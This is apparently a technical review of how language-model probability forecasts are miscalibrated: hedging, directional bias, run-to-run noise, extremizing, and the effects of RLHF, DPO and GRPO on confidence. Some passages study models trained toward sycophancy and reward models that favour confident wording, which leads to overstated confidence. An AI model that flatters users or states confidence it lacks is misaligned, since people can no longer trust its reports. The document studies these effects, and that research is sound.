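Their two examples from o3's reasoning are weak evidence. In one, o3 gave a 60 percent chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It had estimated that such indices rise in about 61 percent of months, so its forecast was reasonable, even though the index did rise. In the other, o3 gave a 97 percent chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, after lowering its estimate from 98 percent to allow for unknowns. Murphy (2026) reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that ForecastBench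 questions about swimming records resolve "yes" about 99 percent of the time. So o3 probably did hedge, but saying 97 instead of 99 percent adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

The scores are better evidence. The simple average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140, and Platt scaling lowered this to 0.1076. That figure may include some of the supervisor's contribution, because the full system has exactly the same score. But a related method that cannot use the supervisor still scored 0.1085. It averages the ten forecasts in log-odds and multiplies the result by √3. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20 and 40 percent and between 60 and 80 percent.

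This correction can improve a model's score even when the original error was a directional bias, so a better score does not prove that the error was a spread error. Suppose three events have true probabilities of 5, 10 and 20 percent, and a model whose only error is a bias toward "yes" doubles the odds of each. Its forecasts are 10, 18 and 33 percent. Multiplying their log-odds by √3 gives 2, 7 and 23 percent, which removes about nine tenths of the avoidable error. When most events are unlikely, pushing forecasts away from 50 percent mainly lowers them, so it also corrects forecasts that are too high. This could matter here because only 15 percent of the ForecastBench questions in Lu and Zhang's study resolved "yes".

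Alur and colleagues also found that the best multiplier on these questions would have been 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' multiplier is close to the one Alur and colleagues actually applied to their system, even though the superforecasters never went through RLHF. Both forecasts combine several forecasters' judgments, which can cause timidity by itself.

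### The same correction on single runs

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested the √3 correction on GPT-5.1 with web search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, giving equal weight to questions from prediction markets and questions generated from datasets. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

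In one appendix, Yuan and colleagues describe the corrected forecasts as averages of several runs, but the scores show that these forecasts came from single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417, so averaging helped about four times as much as the correction hurt. Yuan and colleagues do not report a score for the corrected ten-run average, which would be the closest comparison with the AIA Forecaster.

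The worse score shows that √3 was too strong a correction, not that the single runs were too extreme. If events with a 70 percent forecast happen 73 percent of the time, the forecasts are slightly too close to 50 percent, but the correction would raise them to 81 percent, which is further from 73 than 70 is.

Yuan and colleagues also tried corrections in the opposite direction. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions improved the score by 0.9 to 1.6 percent, although a log-odds version made it 2.3 percent worse. Lowering every forecast by the same proportion improved the score by 1.2 percent. Either a slight upward bias or random error in the forecasts could explain this improvement. GPT-5.1's prompt said that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made its forecasts less extreme, if anything.

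### Noise between runs

Random variation from run to run, usually called *noise*, is a third source of error. In an example from Murphy, a forecasting agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs followed different searches, and their forecasts had a mean of 57 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run found that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update, and gave 28 percent. The site did not display the name in time.

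Noise has a simple effect on the Brier score. Suppose several runs answer the same question, and d is the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

average of (forecast − d)² = (average forecast − d)² + variance of the forecasts.

If forecasts vary between runs with variance v, averaging K independent runs reduces the variance to v/K and improves the expected score by v(1 − 1/K). We can therefore estimate the noise from published scores. For GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0100, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For the AIA Forecaster, single forecasts scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, against 0.1140 for the average, which implies a standard deviation of 7 or 8 percentage points.

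A lean toward "yes" makes a model's forecasts of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100 percent every time. Noise can also make the two forecasts inconsistent, but their sum is too high on some runs and too low on others, so averaging removes the error. Yuan and colleagues generated the opposite of each question and had GPT-5.1 forecast both. The sum was typically about 22 points away from 100 in single runs and about 11 points away with averages of ten runs. If the runs were independent, noise accounts for roughly 85 percent of the squared inconsistency in single runs, and about 8 points of inconsistency would remain however many runs were averaged.

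Better record-keeping can reduce noise before any averaging. Murphy had the agent keep a running summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. On questions from prediction markets, the typical standard deviation between runs fell from 9.4 to 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five-run average improved from about 0.045 to 0.025. Lower noise can directly explain only about 0.002 of this improvement, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The summary must also have reduced the error that the runs shared, for example by leading to better searches.

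Noise makes forecasts too extreme. It increases their variance but leaves their covariance with the outcomes unchanged, so it lowers the slope in Yates's decomposition. Suppose that, without noise, a model's forecasts would have a standard deviation of 20 points and a slope of 1.25, which means the model hedges. Adding as much noise as GPT-5.1 appears to have lowers the slope of single runs to 0.98, so they look almost perfectly calibrated. Averaging ten runs raises the slope to 1.22. A correction for hedging would then help the average but be useless or harmful for single runs.

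### Why averages are timid

Averaging can also make a forecast too timid even when none of the individual forecasts is. Suppose an event starts with a 50 percent chance, and two runs of a model each find a different news article that independently multiplies the odds of the event by four. Each run correctly forecasts 80 percent from its own article. Together, the articles raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance, but the average forecast is still 80 percent. The average is too timid because it doesn't combine the separate evidence behind the two forecasts.

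This happens whenever calibrated forecasts differ from each other. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts, so the slope is 1. Averaging K such forecasters leaves the covariance the same but lowers the variance. If all of them have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the slope of the average is

K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

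This slope is above 1 unless the forecasts are perfectly correlated. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.8 give a slope of 1.22, and the two runs in the example, with a correlation of 0.36, give 1.47.

The right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. In log-odds, the two runs with separate articles need a multiplier of 2, but they would need no correction if they had read the same article and agreed. Alur and colleagues took √3 from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts, rather than fitting it to their own data. When they fitted the multiplier to a different set of forecasting questions, the score on ForecastBench was 0.1104, worse than with √3.

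Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds also makes forecasts somewhat more timid. If one run gives 98 percent and another gives 67, the average probability is about 82 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives about 90. Failed runs can have a similar effect. In Murphy's system, a run that crashes counts as a forecast of 50 percent. If the other four runs give 95 percent, one crash lowers the combined forecast by 9 points if the system averages probabilities, or by 4 if it averages log-odds.

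Recalibration slopes for both single runs and averages would help separate these causes:

| Cause | Slope for single runs | Slope for the average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model hedges on every run | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random noise around calibrated forecasts | Below 1 | About 1 |
| Calibrated runs that find different information | 1 | Above 1 |

Alur's and Yuan's results are consistent with the last row, in which extremizing helps averages but not single runs, and also with a model that is noisy and hedges. Neither study reports both a fitted slope and an intercept, and the two used different models, searches and questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, fits both numbers to market prices and notes that the slope measures timidity only once the intercept accounts for directional bias.

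Murphy tested a fitted correction on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear improvement. He also tried pulling forecasts toward 50 percent when the runs disagreed, but the tuning procedure set the strength of the pull to zero. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling gave small gains, and adding a separate offset for each source of questions increased them slightly. Those offsets correct directional biases that differ between sources, which a single multiplier cannot do.

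### The bias-information-noise model

In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed the *bias-information-noise* (BIN) model, which separates noise from the other sources of error. In this model, each event has a hidden score and happens if the score is above zero. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean determined by the base rate. If 30 percent of events happen, the mean is −0.52, because 30 percent of the curve then lies above zero.

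The forecaster does not see the score but receives a signal related to it. The signals also follow a bell curve, which three numbers describe:

- *Bias* (μ) is the difference between the average signal and the average score.
- *Information* (γ) is the covariance between the signal and the score. It runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the base rate, to 1, for one who knows every outcome.
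- *Noise* (δ) is the variance in the signal that has nothing to do with the score. The total variance of the signal is γ + δ.

The forecaster treats the signal as if it had no bias or noise. Given a signal z, the remaining uncertainty about the score would then have a variance of 1 − γ, so the forecaster reports

Φ(z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If μ and δ really are zero, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. With more information, they move further toward 0 and 100 percent, but remain calibrated.

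Bias in this model is close to directional bias, measured as the mean forecast minus the base rate. With a base rate of 30 percent, a bias of 0.3 and no noise, the mean forecast is 41 percent. Information corresponds roughly to resolution.

Noise produces a spread error. With γ at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, a recalibration line fitted on the bell-curve scale has a slope of about 0.71, so the forecasts are too extreme. Noise also moves the mean forecast slightly toward 50 percent, from 30 to 31 percent in this example. Noise in the BIN model includes more than variation between runs. If a language model always gives weight to an irrelevant fact, the resulting error counts as noise in the BIN model, even though it is the same on every run and averaging runs would not reduce it.

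The model has no parameter for hedging. Noise cannot be negative, so it can make the slope lower than 1 but never higher, and so hedging will look like some other problem. Suppose a calibrated forecaster with γ at 0.3 and a base rate of 30 percent halves every forecast's distance from 50 percent on the bell-curve scale. The mean forecast rises to 38 percent, which looks like a bias toward "yes", and the smaller variation between forecasts looks like a lack of information. With a base rate of 70 percent, the same habit would look like a bias toward "no".

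### Training with five scoring rules

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used the BIN model to study how training changes a model's errors. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. For every training question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. A scoring rule graded the probabilities against the outcome, and training made answers with above-average scores more likely.

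The researchers repeated this with five strictly proper scoring rules that penalize mistakes differently. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50 percent. The Brier and spherical scores weight errors more evenly across the probability scale.

The table shows the results for five forecasts per test question. The last three columns show how much each part of the BIN model contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative value means the part got worse.

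| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 11.0 points | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Lower bias contributed the most under all five rules, though under Beta(8,8) it contributed only slightly more than information. When the researchers took the median of the five forecasts for each question, information contributed more than lower bias under Beta(8,8), at 3.5 percent compared with 1.9 percent. The order stayed the same under the other four rules.

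The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between rules may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues also trained the model three times with each of two rules, the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The average Brier score was 0.1651 after logarithmic training and 0.1662 after Brier training, the reverse of the order in the main experiment. The differences in the BIN model were more stable, with Brier training again giving more information and logarithmic training giving less bias and less noise.

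Taking the median of five forecasts reduces noise without any training. It improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from the best training reward. But the model's calibration error barely changed, falling from 11.0 to 10.7 points. One would expect this if most of the miscalibration was a directional bias, which is the same in every run and does not average out.

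### A lost lean or a learned base rate?

Turtel and colleagues compare the absolute size of the bias, so their results don't show its direction. The untrained forecasts were probably too high, because training lowered many of them. The directional bias can't exceed the ECE, so the untrained model's mean forecast was at most 11 points too high. An 11-point bias would contribute about 0.012 to the Brier score, or 6.5 percent of it. The BIN estimate of bias's contribution is close to this under four of the five rules, so nearly all of the untrained model's miscalibration may have been in one direction.

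Training could have reduced this bias by removing a general lean toward "yes" or a tendency to give middling answers. Or it could have taught the model that questions of this kind usually resolve "no". Only 27.0 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions resolved "yes", so a model that learned only to lower its answers would have looked less biased on the test.

Forecasts too close to 50 percent could explain the original bias. With a base rate of 28.5 percent, moving calibrated forecasts halfway toward 50 percent makes them 10.75 percentage points too high on average. The BIN model would classify most of this error as bias, although it comes from a spread error.

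Learning the base rate can't explain all of the improvement. Subtracting a constant from every untrained forecast could have lowered the Brier score to 0.174 at best, but training with the Brier score lowered it to 0.165. The AUROC, which does not depend on the overall level of the forecasts, also rose from 0.725 to 0.751. But the reduction in bias, the largest part of the improvement, could come mostly from learning the base rate. Turtel and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the base rate, especially for Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities. That rule reduced bias the most, but only slightly more than three of the other rules.

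Asking the same test questions in reverse would help settle this, since 71.5 percent of them would then resolve "yes". The untrained model's forecasts would still be too high if it leaned toward "yes", but too low if it gave middling answers. A trained model that had only learned to give low answers would also be too low on the reversed questions, probably by more than before training. A model that had become better calibrated would be about right on both versions of the questions.

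Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. The training rewarded a good Brier score and penalized the model when its forecasts for an event and its opposite did not add up to 100 percent. This penalty discouraged the shortcut of lowering both forecasts. Compared with GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score improved by 9 percent on the original questions and by 20 percent on the reversed ones. Training on outcomes can therefore improve forecasts without teaching a model to give low answers to everything. However, Yuan's model was given related questions together, while Turtel's was not.

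### Live benchmarks

ForecastBench regularly asks models about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. But it ranks forecasters by a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, which doesn't show whether they hedge or are biased in one direction. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. They projected from the rate of improvement that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

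Some leaderboard forecasts are also weak evidence of a model's own calibration, because one version of the benchmark includes the current prediction-market price in the prompt. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and the model repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A reliability diagram of these forecasts would mostly show how well calibrated the market was.

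*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced the benchmark KalshiBench because ForecastBench focuses on accuracy rather than calibration. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using the outcomes of past questions and human forecasts. They tested it on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated than those from traditional correction methods. Dai and colleagues describe models' stated forecasts as "often overconfident", while Alur and colleagues call them too cautious. The correction's success is consistent with either description, because a trained corrector can make forecasts more or less extreme.

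For models without access to news, most of the remaining error may be impossible to remove with any such correction. Li and colleagues found that four Claude models all had Brier scores of about 0.19 on Polymarket questions, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than always forecasting the base rate. Newer versions did not do significantly better than older ones. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as the base rate, and its 7-billion-parameter model did worse.

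Access to news may also affect whether a system's forecasts are too close to 50 percent or too extreme. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on open prediction markets with and without search, hiding the market prices in both cases. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and hedging moves a forecaster toward that score, so hedging cannot explain the 0.361. Without search, the system must have made many confident forecasts that turned out wrong, and multiplying their log-odds by √3 would have made them worse.

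## What training after pretraining does to each error

The developers of the AIA Forecaster blamed RLHF for forecasts that were too close to 50%. Most research on post-training instead attributes excessive certainty to it, which it could cause in two ways. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's token probabilities on one answer, which is a spread error. Human feedback can also reward confident wording, which raises the model's stated confidence whether or not its answers are right. This is a directional bias because the stated confidence is the model's estimate of its own success.

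### Rewarding the best answer

Suppose the evidence gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being right and answer B a 20 percent chance. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, so the best token probability for A is 80 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers a model produces. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, a model that answers A with probability q has an expected reward of

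0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This is highest when q is 1, so the model should always answer A. Most users want that, since getting the worse answer a fifth of the time doesn't help them. But the token probability now measures how likely the model is to give an answer, and no longer how likely that answer is to be right.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to 0 or 1. The standard penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the starting model gives A a calibrated probability p, the best q satisfies

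log-odds of q = log-odds of p + (2p − 1)/β.

The added term is positive when p is above 50 percent and negative when p is below it, so training pushes every probability away from 50 percent. With β at 1/3, 60 percent becomes 73 percent, 80 becomes 96, and 95 becomes 99.6.

### Repair by temperature

*Temperature scaling* reverses this kind of change. It divides the model's token scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this divides the log-odds by T, which gives a recalibration line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T. A temperature of 2.5 turns 98 percent into 83 and 90 percent into 71. In the example above, it turns 73, 96 and 99.6 percent into 60, 78 and 91, close to the original 60, 80 and 95.

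In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' token probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

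The success of a single temperature suggests that the error was one of spread. Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, and it leaves equal probabilities equal. If RLHF had biased a model toward "true", so that it gave 60 percent to statements that were true 30 percent of the time, no temperature could have lowered the forecast below 50 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same damage in two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The pretrained model's curve is close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's is much further away. OpenAI plotted the token probabilities of all four options. If these add up to 100 percent for each question, the plot can't contain an overall directional bias, so the damage must be in the variance of the gaps.

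Plots that pool all the options can still hide a model's preference for options in a particular position. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) tests models on problems where the right probabilities are known. In one, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red, and GPT-4o gives "red" 99.7 percent of the probability. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, always favours the more numerous colour, as a model trained to give the best answer should. GPT-4.1-mini almost always favours whichever colour comes first in the text. Temperature scaling could weaken that preference but could not make it depend on the number of marbles. Kensho reports that much of the concentration of probability on one option appears after instruction tuning.

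### Newer pairs of models

Temperature scaling still works on more recent models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted one temperature per model to token probabilities on MMLU. The expected calibration error fell from 10.8 to 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7 to 2.3 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8 to 5.2 for Gemma 3 27B. These figures cover only each model's chosen answer, so they don't separate spread error from directional bias. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in every chosen answer, which could correct either error.

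Luo and colleagues learned more by comparing the post-trained models with their pretrained versions. On questions where both versions chose the same answer, the probabilities computed in the intermediate layers were also nearly the same, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence. This is expected if post-training exaggerated an existing preference. They also used the pretrained version as a reference to set the temperature without any correct answers, and reached errors of 2.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points.

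*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, measuring confidence by the average token probability of the answer. The pretrained models gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence, and the post-trained versions gave 560 to 2,061. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.8 to 26.2 points.

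Part of that rise comes from accuracy falling from 55.3 to 45.6 percent. The published figures are unsigned, but the directional bias can't exceed the ECE, so mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. This sum, the *implied confidence*, equals mean confidence if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, as the reliability diagrams suggest it does for the post-trained models. The implied confidence is 71.8 percent for the post-trained Llama, while the pretrained version's mean confidence must have been between 53.5 and 57.1 percent. Roughly 10 of the 26 points therefore come from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence.

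The prompts also differed, since the post-trained models normally received questions in a chat format. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three pairs with identical bare prompts:

| Confident wrong answers | Pretrained | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated 49, 66 and 85 percent of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, Qwen and Llama respectively, so the format matters about as much as the changed weights, or more. The weights also matter, because confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training when the format was removed. The paper nevertheless concludes that the weights account for most of the increase.

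Post-training also seems to have removed information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and used disagreement among the answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models and 0.51 for post-trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The method may explain part of this drop, because a model can give ten identical answers whether the token probability is 96 or 99.9 percent. If the token probabilities still differ between questions, raising the temperature could make the differences visible again.

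### Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning?

Finding which stage of training worsens calibration requires measuring a model after each stage, not only comparing the pretrained model with the finished product. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, using token probabilities from LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, and more passes through the data made it worse still. Synthetic instructions worsened it more than instructions written by volunteers. Three rounds of RLHF afterwards did not make it significantly worse.

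That result is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues used preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. To save computing power, they also ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their instruction-tuning experiments show that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. They report only the ECE, so their results don't distinguish spread error from directional bias.

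*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares three ways of training Qwen3 4B on identical data. Imitating the correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, but calibration got worse under reinforcement learning and under *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The paper attributes the good result to the fact that imitation maximizes the likelihood of the answers, an explanation that applies to token probabilities. It reports both accuracy and mean confidence for each bin, so readers can see the direction of the errors.

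The two findings are compatible because "instruction tuning" covers training on different kinds of data. Training by imitation uses the logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities when the examples are correct answers to the kind of question in the test. General instruction data consists of fluent replies from someone who usually knew the answer, and a model that imitates them learns to answer firmly even when it doesn't know. The DPO result is also limited. For mathematics and trivia, the training taught the model only to prefer an answer to no answer, because the "worse" answer in each pair was an empty string.

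Huang and colleagues followed a model from the Llama 3.1 8B family through successive training stages. Instruction tuning narrowed the choice of the first token, and preference training then widened the top answer's lead over the others. Capping that lead during DPO reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35 percent compared with ordinary DPO.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether a bad reward alone would ruin calibration. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's ECE was 9.7 points before this training and 10.3 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 9.9 points.

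Despite the paper's title, its result is null and not very informative. The starting model already corrected planted errors in two of three sampled replies, so it had probably gone through post-training before the experiment. The bonus rewarded confident words, but Sahoo measured the token probabilities of the four options, so a rise in stated confidence would not have appeared in the results. The ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

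### Reward models and confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects a reward model's preferences. They took pairs of answers in which one was better and appended a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward model consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. The reward model also chose the worse answer much more often when that answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one.

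A model trained on such rewards scores higher by stating high confidence in every answer, because the bonus doesn't depend on being right. To test the effect, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. One version used ordinary prompts. Another used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence directly affected the scores the model learned to give.

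They also tried two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on examples in which better answers deserve high confidence and worse answers low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and removes the score before it rates the answer. The final reward is

r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5),

where r is the rating and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore raises the reward for answers with above-average ratings and lowers it for the others.

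Leng and colleagues report an ECE without a sign, but the implied confidence shows what happened. These are the figures for Llama when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Test | Accuracy after PPO | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO, confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Science | 91% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
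| Common sense | 76% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | 47% | 87% | 89% | 99% | 87% | 79% |
| Counting objects | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Professional knowledge | 50% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Ordinary PPO raised implied confidence by less than 2 points on every test. Llama's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy improved, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse. The model was already far too confident before any RLHF. Training on prompts that asked for confidence had a much clearer effect. The model then gave the top score almost every time, and its AUROC fell to 0.5 or slightly above.

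Both corrections mainly reduced the directional bias. PPO-C lowered implied confidence by 5 to 20 points compared with PPO on confidence prompts, but the AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.59, so the model still barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The PPO-C reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, because it changes linearly with the stated confidence s. The model earns the most reward by stating 1 when it expects an above-average rating and 0 otherwise, so longer training could replace the directional bias with a spread error.

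### Checkable rewards

Training can raise a model's confidence even when a program checks the answers and no reward model favours a confident tone. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Mean confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from about 88 percent to more than 98 percent.

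One cause is the concentration described above. Ma and colleagues state a theorem that, without a countermeasure, the best strategy puts all the probability on one correct response. They prove only that this is one of the best strategies, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The theorem holds as stated when a question has just one correct response. They also point out that if a model's confident responses are right more often than its hesitant ones, reinforcing the right responses also raises its stated confidence.

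Greater confidence doesn't have to mean worse calibration, because accuracy rises too. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the results were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49% | 31 points | 80% | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60% | 25 | 85% | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46% | 44 | 90% | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57% | 37 | 95% | 0.53 |

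Accuracy rose by 11 points and implied confidence by only about 5, so the ECE fell for both signals. What got worse was discrimination.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the training made overconfidence worse, based on a one-sided version of the ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, this measure can never be larger than the ECE, but for token probabilities after training they report 36 points against an ECE of 25, so they must have calculated it some other way. The rise in mean confidence on AIME doesn't match their table either. A mean of 98 percent with an accuracy of 42.5 percent would require an ECE of at least 55 points, but the table gives 37.

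The one-sided measure also fell for stated confidence, from 43 to 36 points. This experiment is therefore evidence that checkable rewards raise confidence, but not that they increase directional bias. By contrast, the stated confidence of Hathidara's household agent hardly changed when the reward covered only success and formatting.

### Rewarding calibration

If post-training distorts confidence because the reward ignores it, adding a proper scoring rule to the reward should help. Damani and colleagues proposed this in 2025 with a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model states s, and both parts have equal weight, the expected reward is

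p − [(s − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (s − p)².

The reward is highest when the model states s = p, and this maximum increases with p. In principle, the model therefore cannot increase its reward by giving a worse answer to look better calibrated.

Ma and colleagues tested RLCR against ordinary GRPO, using stated confidence for both:

| Test | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: implied confidence | RLCR: accuracy | RLCR: implied confidence |
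|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88% | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| AMC 2023 | 72% | 100% | 75% | 89% |
| AMC 2024 | 59% | 96% | 61% | 74% |
| AIME 2024 | 40% | 92% | 33% | 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 28% | 88% | 24% | 38% |

RLCR greatly reduced the directional bias on every test. Confidence now fell from 95 to 38 percent as the problems got harder, so the model had not simply learned to give one lower number. The average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.75, which means the confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some spread error may remain, because Ma and colleagues report that RLCR pushed individual confidence scores toward the extremes.

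They also argue that RLCR sacrifices accuracy. In the table, it was more accurate than GRPO on three tests and less accurate on the two AIME contests, which have only 30 problems each. The average difference was about 1 point. Their claim looks stronger when they compare RLCR with a GRPO model that didn't have to state its confidence. That model averaged 60 percent, against RLCR's 57.

The paper's own method, DCPO, separately rewards the reasoning for a correct answer and the confidence score for being close to a target. That target combines the result of the response with the success rate of all sampled responses to the same question. DCPO reached an average accuracy of 61 percent and an ECE of 13 points, compared with an ECE of 14 points for RLCR.

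DCPO measures closeness by the absolute difference, which is not a proper score. Suppose 70 percent of responses to a question are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 85 percent for a right response and 35 percent for a wrong one, and a model that can't tell whether its response is right does best by stating 85 percent rather than 70. In theory, DCPO therefore leaves an incentive for spread error that RLCR does not.

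### What a causal test of RLHF needs

To show that RLHF causes either error, researchers need checkpoints from a single training run, saved just before and just after the RLHF stage. They also need a control run that starts from the same pre-RLHF checkpoint and trains for the same number of steps with a different reward. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of RLHF from those of instruction tuning and further training in general.

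Leng and colleagues come closest to isolating the reward model's effect on stated confidence. They compare PPO on confidence prompts with PPO-M, which uses the same starting model and prompts but a corrected reward model. Implied confidence was 99 to 100 percent with the ordinary reward model and 87 to 98 percent with the corrected one. This is good evidence that a reward model that favors high stated confidence can cause a directional bias, at least in a small model trained on prompts that ask for confidence scores.

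Every checkpoint should also answer the same questions in the same format. Huang and colleagues' results with bare prompts show how large an effect a chat format can have. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A thorough test would record both token probabilities and stated confidence for each answer, since RLHF could affect one without the other.

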